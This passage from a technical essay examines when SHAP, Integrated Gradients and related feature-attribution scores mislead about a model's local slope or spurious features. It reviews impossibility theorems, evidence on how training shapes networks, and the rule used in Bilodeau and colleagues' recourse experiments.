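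The standard deviation of a matters even more. For the interval from 0.5 to 2, the score has the wrong sign in fewer than one in a million models if the standard deviation is 0.1, and in about 6% if it is 10. At 0.1, nearly every model is almost the falling line −x, so its score is correctly negative. At 10, the term a·x² usually outweighs −x, so the slope and the score both take the sign of a. Errors are common only when the two terms are of similar size. The error rate peaks at 29.1%, when the standard deviation is about 1.16, so the standard normal is close to the scale that produces the most errors.

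Moving the centre of the distribution can raise the error rate further. If a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, nearly every draw falls between 0.5 and 2, so the sign is wrong almost every time. The same family of curves can produce any error rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, depending on how a is distributed.

An error rate also needs something to compare it with. A user could ignore the scores and answer "falling" every time.

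| Standard deviation of a | Sign of the score is wrong | "Falling" is wrong | Rising models that have a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than one in a million | less than one in a million | almost none |
| 1 | 28.6% | 30.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 48.0% | 87.6% |

At a standard deviation of 1, the scores reduce the error rate by little more than two percentage points. At 0.1, the sign of the score is almost never wrong, but it adds practically nothing, because the output almost always falls and the few models whose output rises also have negative scores. The scores are useful only at 10. So a low error rate on typical models doesn't by itself show that the scores are informative. A test on real networks needs to compare the scores with what the user could have guessed without them.

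Proposition 3.10 shows that feature attributions can have the wrong sign on ordinary parabolas drawn at random, not only on models designed to deceive. But nobody has suggested that training draws models from this family, so the 25% figure is not an estimate for trained networks.

### Counting Boolean functions

One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to count every possible function. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) did this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* for classifiers that take four yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1. Four such features give 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such classifiers. They computed exact Shapley values for every input to every classifier, with all 16 inputs equally likely as the baseline.

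Their definition of a misleading score comes from logic. For a given input, some sets of features guarantee the output as long as those features keep their values, but lose that guarantee if any feature is removed from the set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

For example, suppose the classifier returns x_2 if x_1 = 1, and x_3 if x_1 = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. The values of x_1 and x_2 alone guarantee this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 1/8. As in Amoukou and Brunel's model with a switch, SHAP credits feature 3 for the effect it would have had if x_1 had been 0.

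Huang and Marques-Silva counted four kinds of misleading score. Figures marked "at most" in the last column are upper limits because one input can contain several cases.

| Misleading score | Functions with at least one case | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | at most 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
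| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | at most 4.1% |
| At the same input, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one has zero | 4.0% | at most 0.6% |

In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at least one of the function's 16 inputs, but across all inputs of all functions, this happens in 10% of cases. In more than 1,500 of the roughly one million cases, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one. In one of these, the irrelevant feature scores −0.172 and each of the three relevant features scores +0.120.

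Their definition only partly matches the questions about local behaviour. Flipping an irrelevant feature alone never changes the output, so a non-zero score for it misleads someone who wants to know whether the output responds to that feature. But flipping a relevant feature alone may not change the output either. In the same classifier, the input (1, 1, 1) gives 1. Feature 1 is relevant because x_1 and x_2 together guarantee the output, but its Shapley value is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva count this as misleading, but flipping x_1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a user who took the zero to mean "no local effect" would be right.

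A deeper problem with extending the count to trained models is that counting all functions equally amounts to choosing each of the 16 outputs by tossing a fair coin. Someone who knows 15 of the outputs then knows nothing about the last one, because two functions remain and they disagree on it, so no learning algorithm could do better than guess. Machine learning works because real problems aren't like this, so a classifier that generalises well is not typical of the 65,536 functions.

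Trained models can have a higher failure rate than the uniform count over all functions. Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features and checked every possible input to each tree. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 3.1% of inputs for the best tree and 59.4% for the worst. For five of the six trees, the rate was higher than the 10% for all four-variable functions. They found no relevant feature with a score of zero in any of the trees. The comparison with the 10% figure is loose, since the trees used six to ten features and so had more pairs that could be misordered, and the datasets follow artificial rules such as parity checks.

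The paper's abstract claims that Shapley values "will necessarily yield provably misleading information" and supports this by stating that there are classifiers for which they do. In a later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge that the first one left open whether the failures are limited to very small functions or to a negligible share of functions. They prove that functions with misleading scores can be constructed for any number of features above two or three, depending on the kind of failure. The failures are therefore not limited to very small functions, but the proof doesn't establish what share of functions is affected. Huang and Marques-Silva are confident that the number is significant, but a large number can still be a tiny share: there are 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables and about 4.3 billion of five.

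### Some model, some input, every input

Several impossibility theorems about attribution are cited alongside the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, and they differ in which models and inputs they cover.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) asked for two properties of feature scores in models made of linear pieces. Within a single piece, the scores should depend only on that piece's weights and intercept. The scores and the input together must also determine the output, which is a loose form of completeness. Integrated Gradients lacks the first property. In one of their examples, a model computes x_1 + 3x_2 when both features are at most 1 and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (10, 6) at the input (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips even though both inputs lie on the same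 piece, where the output is three times as sensitive to x_1 as to x_2.

Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, Srinivas and Fleuret's Proposition 1 means that every method fails on some models. Its wording, which begins with "for any piecewise-linear function" and ends with "in general", makes it sound as if every such model were affected, but the proof is about a family of models that share the same pieces. With D features, a linear piece has D weights and an intercept, while an attribution has only D scores. If the scores vary continuously with the weights and intercept, two different models must receive the same scores on some piece, and at nearly every input there the scores will not determine the output. Srinivas and Fleuret list exceptions, including linear models and ReLU networks without bias terms.

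Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a theorem that applies to every model except those as simple as the explanation itself. They show that eight methods, including Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, all fit a linear model to f. The methods differ in the region over which they fit it and in how they measure the error. The plain gradient uses a vanishingly small region around the example, and Integrated Gradients uses the line from the example to the baseline. They then prove (Theorem 3) that for any explanation there is some region where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible simple model.

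This result covers every trained network that isn't linear, but it is weaker than it looks because the user doesn't choose the region. The proof works by finding an input where the explanation does badly and then drawing a region around it. For the curve 4x − x², the tangent at x = 3 is off by 0.01 at x = 2.9 and by 9 at x = 0. The error at x = 0 doesn't matter to a user who asked only about the area near 3. Han and colleagues conclude that one should specify the region before choosing the method, as the definition of local behaviour does by fixing δ.

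Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, set two requirements for an attribution method. Wherever a user can improve the decision sufficiently by moving at most a distance δ, the attribution must point in a direction that achieves this. The attribution must also be continuous, so that similar people get similar advice. They prove that, for almost any way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

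The parabola f(x) = x² is such a model. Suppose a user can move by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.5. Only a move to the right works when x is above 0.25, only a move to the left works when x is below −0.25, and either works in between. The attribution must therefore be positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though a move either way would work.

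The guaranteed failure here may be confined to a single input. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x for the parabola and is right everywhere except at 0. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing such cases as too rare to matter. If a method is discontinuous instead, its advice jumps at some point, and everyone near that point has close neighbours who receive very different advice. In extreme cases, every user could be close to such a jump. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models. For models with one feature, they give an exact condition for when it occurs, which someone who knows the model can check.

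Particular methods can do much worse than the theorem requires. Fokkema and colleagues also compute Integrated Gradients for the bell curve f(x) = e^(−x²), with a baseline of 0, for a user who wants to lower the output. The score is negative at every input except 0, which they read as advice to move left. But for every x greater than δ, only a move to the right helps, so the advice is wrong there for the same reason as with the V.

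| Theorem | Which models are affected | Where the failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues | at least one of each pair with the same scores and opposite behaviour | at nearly any example the user picks |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | at least one of two models with the same scores on a piece | at nearly every input on that piece |
| Han and colleagues | every model that is not as simple as the explanation | in some region, which the user does not choose |
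| Fokkema and colleagues | some models, which defeat every method | at one input or more |

None of the four gives the share of models or users affected. They also concern different properties, which are easy to confuse. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a paper about rankings of correlated features, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". No such proof is possible, because SHAP has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues start from methods that have both.

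## Does training keep networks away from the counterexamples?

None of these theorems takes account of training, which is a strong point in favor of the typical-case reading. Almost all the functions a large network could compute would be useless as models because they don't fit the data or don't generalize to new examples. Training selects from the tiny fraction that do both. If scores and slopes agree for those functions, a proof about the whole class doesn't limit how well attributions work in practice.

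Bilodeau and colleagues allow for this reply, writing that their theory does not exclude help from "additional structure extracted from the training data or learning algorithm". They also say that beating random guessing with complete and linear methods requires more structure than the standard neural network setting provides.

Structure supports the reply only if it makes one of two models with the same score, such as the falling line and the V, much less likely than the other. This is a demanding test because both models are additive, have at most two linear pieces, and are nowhere much steeper than 1.

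### A bias towards simple functions

The best evidence that training favours a small part of the class comes from work on simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that compute functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Those inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 outputs can be compressed. The frequency of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased. Even in a version of the network with a deliberately weakened bias towards simplicity, they estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

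Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 labels, yet the networks did much better than chance on the other 64 inputs when the target function was simple, and the network with the stronger bias did best. All the networks did poorly on very complex targets. Networks with a weaker bias also generalised worse on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, although these datasets were too large for the full calculation.

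This supports the claim that training picks from a tiny part of the class, but it doesn't show that scores and slopes agree there, and yes-or-no inputs have no slopes. A preference for simple functions would favour the falling line over the V if both fitted the data equally well. But some data are V-shaped. Suppose a patient's risk is lowest at a moderate value of some measurement and rises on either side. If t is the measurement minus that value, the simplest continuous function that fits is f(t) = |t|. With the baseline spread evenly over [−1, 1], the average output is 0.5 and the score is |t| − 0.5.

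| Range of t | Slope | Score | Score divided by t |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −1 | positive | negative |
| −0.5 to 0 | −1 | negative | positive |
| 0 to 0.5 | +1 | negative | negative |
| 0.5 to 1 | +1 | positive | positive |

The rule "a positive score means a rising output" is right in the second and fourth rows, which make up half of all examples. A second rule divides the score by the feature's distance from its mean, which recovers the slope of a linear model. It gives the right sign in the first and fourth rows, also half of all examples, so neither rule beats random guessing on this model. A stronger bias towards simplicity wouldn't prevent this, since the V is already the simplest function that fits.

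### Few interactions between features

A trained network may also combine its features in far fewer ways than it could. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, looked for this structure in language models. They masked some of the words in a text, recorded the model's output, and repeated this for thousands of different choices of words. Then they approximated the output by a sum of terms, each depending on one group of words. A text of n words has 2ⁿ groups, but a small number of them accounted for most of the output, and most of those contained fewer than five words.

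In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran SPEX on samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task until its sum explained more than 90% of the variance in the output across masks (an R² above 0.9). The important groups were also nested, since on average more than 80% of the groups made by removing one member from a top-ranked group were top-ranked too. On reviews of 256 to 512 words, their faster method needed only about 200 terms to match the fit of its full version.

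These regularities are striking, but they can't exclude the counterexamples, because even the strictest possible limit on interactions would still allow every additive model.

Additivity makes SHAP scores easy to interpret, but not as slopes. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that a feature's marginal SHAP score in an additive model equals its function f_j minus that function's average, even if the features depend on one another. They checked this with the standard SHAP software on an additive model trained on a travel dataset. For the feature they plotted, the scores fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. That curve is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, but the scores vary with the height of the steps. They conclude that SHAP scores are "unrelated to the gradient".

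Additivity does help someone who has scores for many examples. Plotted against the feature's value, they trace the curve f_j, shifted down by its average, and one can see where it rises and falls. Interactions blur the plot. SHAP divides the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved, so that

φ_i = f_i + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + …

where f_ij is the joint effect of features i and j beyond their separate effects, and so on. Two people with the same income can then have different scores for income, and the points scatter around the curve. The fewer and weaker the interactions, the better such a plot works. But a loan applicant who receives a single list of scores has one point on each curve and can't tell which way the curve is heading.

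On tabular data, models often need few interactions between features. Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four datasets, but didn't include neural networks. The additive models were fairly competitive, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had many interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive models.

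The reply is stronger for questions about removing a feature. In the language-model studies, a word is either present or masked, so there are no intermediate values where its effect could be nonlinear. If the words did not interact, a word's exact SHAP score, with the fully masked text as the baseline, would equal the change in output from deleting it. The theorem doesn't apply here either, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to discrete features with more than a few values.

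Even one interaction between two words can undo this. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give one score per word credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment and don't show that the two work as a pair. Suppose "fails" lowers the output by 2 when "never" is masked and raises it by 2 when "never" is present. Its SHAP score is the average, 0, yet deleting "fails" from the actual sentence lowers the output by 2.

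Such interactions can lead a model to a wrong answer even when there are few of them. In another example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answers a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answers wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributes the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX finds a harmful interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model is responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

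### Smoothness

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that some counterexamples have gentle slopes, so limiting how steep networks can be does not rule out all the counterexamples, even if trained networks change more gently than the theorem allows.

A limit on curvature has the same weakness. Dividing 4x − x² by 100 makes it a hundred times less curved, but its score at x = 3 still has the opposite sign to its slope. Limiting curvature can help only if the curvature is small compared with the score.

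Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, set out to answer the objection that earlier failures involved artificial models with jumps. They built a family of continuous models with two features, each between 0 and 2, and explained the example (1, 1). Whenever x_1 = 1 the output is 1, so changing feature 2 alone has no effect at the example, however large the change. Feature 1 does have an effect. In one model from the family, the output falls by 1 per unit as x_1 decreases from 1 and rises by 5 per unit as it increases.

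The SHAP scores for that model are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, so someone looking for spurious features would get both wrong. They follow from four averages:

| Features fixed at their example values | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 2 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 raises the average by 1 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 1 if it is fixed second, so its score is 0. Fixing feature 2 raises the average by 2 if it is fixed first and leaves it unchanged if it is fixed second, so its score is 1.

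These models are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their steepness has a finite limit. This rules out jumps but is a weak restriction, since every ReLU network satisfies it. In this model, the slope in x_1 reaches 29 in one corner. Models in the family with smaller slopes have smaller errors. If no slope in either feature exceeds 2, the score of feature 2 can be at most 1/28. The zero for feature 1 is also less surprising than it looks, because the example's value of 1 is the feature's mean, where even a straight line scores 0.

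Létoffé and colleagues then remove the creases. In a narrow strip around each crease, they replace the function with polynomials that join the rest smoothly and keep the averages, and therefore the scores, unchanged. The new function can have as many derivatives as one likes, so requiring more derivatives does not prevent the failure. However, they built all these models by hand rather than training them.

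### Gradients that follow the data

The gradients of trained image classifiers often have a recognisable structure, although training doesn't seem to require it. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), another paper by Srinivas and Fleuret, shows how little it requires. A classifier computes a number z_i for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

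p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Two classifiers that agree on every prediction can therefore have very different logit gradients. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores of the logits likewise change by the scores of g.

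Since arbitrary gradients are possible, the structure of trained networks' gradients needs an explanation. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* proposes that a classifier contains an implicit model of the data. Under this hypothesis, the logit of a class behaves like the log probability density of inputs in that class, so its gradient points towards more typical members. The gradients are meaningful if this implicit model matches the real distribution.

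That would help the plain gradient, but not methods that use a distant baseline. Suppose that among images of a certain class, one pixel's brightness follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance ½. Its log density is 4x − x² plus a constant. This is the earlier curve, which at x = 3 had a score of +3 relative to a baseline of 0 and a slope of −2. At x = 3, the pixel is brighter than is typical for the class. Its brightness raises the logit compared with black, but making it slightly darker would raise the logit further.

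The score has the wrong sign, opposite to the slope's, for any brightness between 2 and 4. This range contains 49.8% of the class's own images, so the error is common even though the logit in this example follows the data perfectly. Real images have many dependent pixels, so this percentage doesn't apply to them. But the cause is general, because a density that peaks at typical values rises on one side of the peak and falls on the other, so its slope must change sign.

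Ordinary training does not always produce meaningful gradients either. Günther and colleagues, summarising earlier work on image classifiers, report that networks trained without special constraints often have noisy gradients that are hard to interpret. Interpretable gradients are more common in networks that resist small adversarial changes to their inputs.

### Inputs that the training data do not cover

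Training constrains a network much less on inputs unlike its training examples, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often evaluate the network on such inputs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients evaluates it on a series of darkened copies of the image, which the training set may not contain. Marginal SHAP has this problem even when the baseline is the training data, because it combines some features of the example being explained with the remaining features of a randomly drawn one, and the result may be unlike any real input.

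Suppose a model has two features that are always equal in the training data, with values spread evenly over [−1, 1], and the correct output is their common value. Consider the models

f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c · max(0, x_1 − x_2 − 0.2)

The last term is zero on all the training data, so every value of c fits them perfectly. It is also zero for any input whose two features differ by less than 0.2. At the example (0.5, 0.5), raising feature 1 by 0.1 therefore raises the output by 0.1, and changing feature 2 by 0.1 does nothing, whatever c is. But SHAP also evaluates inputs such as (0.5, −0.8), where the last term matters. With the training data as the baseline, the scores are

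φ_1 = 0.5 + 0.2c and φ_2 = −0.2c

For c = 0, the scores are 0.5 and 0, which reflect the features' effects near the example reasonably well. For c = −5, the scores are −0.5 and 1. The feature that raises the output now has a negative score, and the feature with no local effect has the larger score. The training data can't prevent this because the two models give the same output on every training input.

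A bias towards simplicity should help most here, because the simplest of these models has c = 0 and a learner with a strong bias would tend towards it. It is less clear how reliably this happens. Mingard and colleagues trained their network from 1,000 random starting points. Every run fit the same 64 inputs perfectly, but the runs produced many different functions on the other 64. With the stronger bias, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. So the bias makes some functions more likely than others on unseen inputs, but it doesn't lead every run to the same one. The study doesn't compute attributions, and its unseen inputs came from the same small set as the training inputs, so we can't infer from it how far attribution scores would vary between runs.

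This also matters when features are strongly correlated but not identical. Few examples show what the output should be when the two features differ, so training may settle the question more or less by accident. Caraker and colleagues calculate how unequal the features' scores can be under different algorithms. For boosted trees, they derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two features with correlation ρ, which is about 5 when ρ is 0.9. For the Lasso, a linear method that can drop one of the two features, the ratio is infinite. Unequal scores aren't necessarily wrong, since the model may rely on one feature more than the other. But the scores can depend on a choice that training leaves open.

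### What structure would be enough

The sign of a score matches the direction of the slope at an example only if the model behaves there roughly as it does on average between the baseline and the example. With a single baseline input, dividing a feature's Integrated Gradients score by the feature's change from baseline gives its average slope along the line. The sign is right as long as the slope at the example differs from this average by less than the size of the average. If the average slope is 2, the slope at the example can be anywhere between 0 and 4. The model can therefore be far from linear, but it can't reverse direction between the baseline and the example, as 4x − x² does.

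Another sufficient condition is that the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, whatever the values of the other features. Every switch of the feature from its baseline value to its example value then moves the output the same way, and so does the feature's change at every step along the line that Integrated Gradients uses. For a single baseline input, the score divided by the distance therefore has the right sign under both methods, with or without interactions. Many real relationships may be like this; for example, a higher income might never count against a borrower.

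Even this isn't quite enough when the baseline is a distribution. The function f(t) = e^(3t) rises everywhere. If the baseline is spread evenly over [−1, 1], the function's average output is about 3.34, which it reaches at t = 0.40. An example between 0 and 0.40 is above the baseline's mean of 0 but has a below-average output. Its score is therefore negative, and dividing it by the positive distance from the mean gives a negative slope, even though the function is rising. These examples make up 20% of the baseline. The curve's bend causes the error, so a straighter function would have fewer such examples.

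Showing that trained networks are simple, smooth or low in interactions doesn't show that they meet these conditions. A V-shaped function is simple, and a parabola is smooth and has no interactions, but both switch between rising and falling. Mingard and colleagues' complexity measure for functions of yes-or-no inputs can't detect this, and Bordt and von Luxburg's interaction measure doesn't depend on the shape of the individual curves.

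The language-model studies come closest to measuring near-linearity. If a model's output were a sum of contributions from the words present, exact SHAP scores would predict it perfectly under any mask, with an R² of 1. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP has an R² below 0 in the earlier SPEX experiments, which means that adding up the scores predicts the masked outputs worse than always guessing their average. Some of this error may come from estimating the scores with a limited number of queries. The Lasso, which fits one coefficient per word directly to the masked outputs, did considerably better. But its fit levelled off as the number of queries grew, while the method that includes interactions kept improving and was roughly 15 to 25% better on average.

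These language models are not close to linear between a fully masked text and the real one. The result is for masks that remove about half the words at a time, a much larger change than users ask about when seeking recourse. It also doesn't directly apply to tabular or image networks, whose features can move by small amounts. Finding out for those networks requires computing attribution scores and comparing them with how the output changes near the example.

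## What did the theorem's authors find in trained networks?

Alongside the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on real data and checked how often attribution scores gave the right answer about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. For recourse, however, the result depends heavily on the rule that turned each score into an answer, and that rule would also do no better than chance on many linear models.

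### How the experiments worked

Bilodeau and colleagues presented an early version on a poster, using a wine quality dataset and the image dataset CIFAR-10. The final version uses five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks to high accuracy, each from a different random seed, and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

They found the true answers by changing one feature by up to 10% of its range, keeping the other features fixed and recording the networks' output. For recourse, the true answer was whether the output rose or fell as the feature increased. For spurious features, it was whether the output stayed flat or varied.

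The tests then had to give the same answers from the scores alone. The recourse test answers "rising" if the feature's score is above a threshold. The spurious-feature test answers "varying" if the score's absolute value is above a threshold. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds.

Each threshold produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate. In the recourse task, the first is the share of rising cases that the test labels as rising, and the second is the share of falling cases that it labels as rising. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect test reaches the top left corner, where the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0%. A test that ignores the scores labels rising and falling cases as rising equally often, so its curve lies on the diagonal.

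The curve also prevents a test from looking good just because one answer is more common. According to the poster, random guessing can be more than 50% accurate on unbalanced data. If 80% of cases are falling, someone who always answers "falling" is right 80% of the time, but both rates are zero, which puts the result on the diagonal.

These rates are averages over trained networks and real examples, so the experiments address typical cases rather than the worst case. The poster describes results near the diagonal "as prescribed by theory", but a worst-case theorem doesn't imply that average results will fall there.

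### What they found

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every dataset. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance. Setting each feature's baseline to its minimum value worked better than setting it to zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues plotted these results as curves but did not report the area under them. That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen rising case scores higher than a randomly chosen falling case, so it is 1 for a perfect test and ½ for guessing. Without it, readers can see that a curve is near the diagonal, but not exactly how near, or how much the minimum baseline helped.

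The samples are also fairly small. Ten networks and 20 examples give 200 cases per feature. If half of them are rising and all are independent, the standard error at a true rate of 50% is 5 percentage points. Networks trained on the same data probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. A small advantage over guessing could easily go unnoticed, though a method that was usually right should have stood out.

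Taken at face value, these results weaken the defense of SHAP that trained networks are benign. Nobody designed these networks to produce misleading attribution scores, but the scores still gave almost no help.

### The same rule on a linear model

A linear model is the easiest possible case, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that all the methods they tested recover it exactly. But a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score gives the slope only after it is divided by the feature's distance from its mean, and the recourse test instead compares the raw score with the same threshold for every example.

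Suppose two linear models have slopes of +2 and −2 in the same feature, and four examples lie at different distances from that feature's mean.

| Distance from the mean | Score if the slope is +2 | Score if the slope is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | +4 |
| −1 | −2 | +2 |
| +1 | +2 | −2 |
| +2 | +4 | −4 |

Both models produce the same four scores, in opposite order. Under either model, the test returns "rising" for one of the four examples at a threshold of 3, two at a threshold of 0, and three at −3. The true and false positive rates are equal at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal. But dividing each score by the distance in the first column gives the correct slope in all eight cases.

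With a threshold of 0, the test is right about both models for the two examples above the mean and wrong about both for the two below it. Pooling the examples hides this pattern and makes scores that fully reveal the model look useless.

This argument follows from the paper's definitions, but Bilodeau and colleagues do not report it as a finding. It requires the feature's values to be spread symmetrically around the mean, but the slopes can differ in size. If they are +2 and −1, the curve rises above the diagonal on one side and falls below it on the other, but the area under it is still exactly ½.

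Skewed features can be worse. Suppose 80% of people have an income one unit below the mean and the other 20% have an income four units above it. A linear model whose output rises with income gives the 80% a negative score for income, and one whose output falls with income gives them a positive score. The sign is wrong for 80% of people under either model, and the area under the curve is 0.36. A tabular dataset with many skewed features could therefore push the curve well away from the diagonal, even if every network trained on it were linear.

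The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, because it returns the slope itself. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) puts the gradient and SmoothGrad in a separate group for this reason. In its regression example, both methods give a feature with a linear effect a score of about 1, whatever the feature's value. The paper considers them unsuitable for measuring how much a feature contributed to a particular prediction, but a user seeking recourse needs the slope. LIME's coefficients are also slopes, taken from a simple model fitted near the example. One would therefore expect the advantage these three methods had on some tabular tasks even if the networks had been close to linear.

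*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline, which makes the cause easier to see. For a linear model, this gives exactly the same scores as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and the paper confirms this numerically. So a method that finds the slope perfectly would fall to the diagonal in the recourse test if someone multiplied its answer by this distance, which the user already knows.

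### What the minimum baseline changes

Bilodeau and colleagues centred the tabular data, so their zero baseline was each feature's mean. Using each feature's minimum instead puts every example's value at or above the baseline.

In the example above, suppose the baseline is the lowest value in the data, three units below the mean. The four examples are then 1, 2, 4 and 5 units above the baseline. The rising model's scores are 2, 4, 8 and 10, and the falling model's are −2, −4, −8 and −10. A threshold of 0 now separates the two models perfectly. This also holds for curved models whose output only rises or only falls with the feature.

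So if many of the errors came from which side of the mean an input was on, a minimum baseline should improve the results, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that it did. Some other explanations for the poor results don't predict this improvement. For f(x) = x², again with a baseline of −3, the scores at x = 1 and x = −1 are both −8, although the output is rising at x = 1 and falling at x = −1. If the networks had mostly behaved like this parabola, the test would have stayed at chance with the minimum baseline.

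This suggests that on at least some tabular tasks the output tended to move in one direction across much of the feature's range. The evidence is indirect, though. Changing the baseline also changes which part of the model the score averages over and can change scores drastically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists sensitivity to the baseline among the common failures of attribution methods.

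A rerun could settle this with little extra work. It would use the same networks, examples and scores, but divide each score by the feature's distance from its baseline before applying the threshold. It would have to leave out examples almost exactly at the baseline, where the division magnifies small errors. If the curves rose well above the diagonal, the original result would mostly reflect the rule. If they stayed near the diagonal, many trained networks would have slopes that differ from their average behaviour, as the V does. Nobody appears to have published such a rerun, and Bilodeau and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply on this point.

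### Why the theorem still holds

None of this affects the proof. Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues fixes the example before the user chooses a test, so the test can depend on the example's values in any way. For example, it can divide by the distance from the mean, or use one rule above the mean and another below it.

These tests also fail on the line and the V. Both models score −0.5 at x = 0.5, with a baseline whose mean is 0. Dividing that score by 0.5 gives a slope of −1 for both, which is right for the falling line but wrong for the V, whose slope there is +1. The theorem therefore covers many more tests than the experiments tried, and the experiments can't show that the better tests also fail on trained networks.

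Other researchers had noticed before the theorem that a feature's score alone doesn't show which way to change the feature. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, studied people who want to reverse an adverse decision, such as a refused loan. They show two applicants with similar Shapley values for the same feature, one of whom has to lower it while the other has to raise it. To fix this, they replace the usual baseline with inputs similar to the applicant's that received the favourable decision, and they report with each score whether the applicant's value is above or below the average of those inputs. In a linear model, this supplies the missing direction, because if the score shows that a feature raised the risk of refusal compared with successful applicants, moving it towards their average lowers the risk.

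Which side of the baseline an input is on also matters in the bell-curve example from Fokkema and colleagues, where the Integrated Gradients score is negative on both sides of the peak. Dividing the score by x, the signed distance from the baseline, correctly gives a positive slope on the left and a negative one on the right. The conflict that Fokkema and colleagues prove between recourse and robustness remains, because the divided score passes through zero at the peak and gives no direction there, even though moving either way would lower the output.

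For some curved models, a feature's Shapley value and its side of the mean are still not enough to predict the effect of changing the feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a person whose value for a feature is somewhat above average and whose Shapley value for it is positive. This person might reasonably conclude that raising the feature further would raise the model's score for them, but it wouldn't.

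### Did they test the rule that people use?

The raw-score rule is defensible as a test of how people use attribution scores in practice. A user who reads a positive SHAP score as "more of this feature raises the output" is using the same rule with a threshold of 0. If that reading is common, its failure to beat chance on real networks matters, even if a more careful reader could have done better with the same scores.

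Inferring a feature's effect from its attribution score does seem to be common. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and found that 75.4% of the papers drew conclusions about direction from the attributions and 97.8% about strength. One of its examples reads, "Positive SHAP values indicate that the variable has a facilitative effect". This is the raw-score rule almost word for word, but applied to the real-world outcome rather than the model's output.

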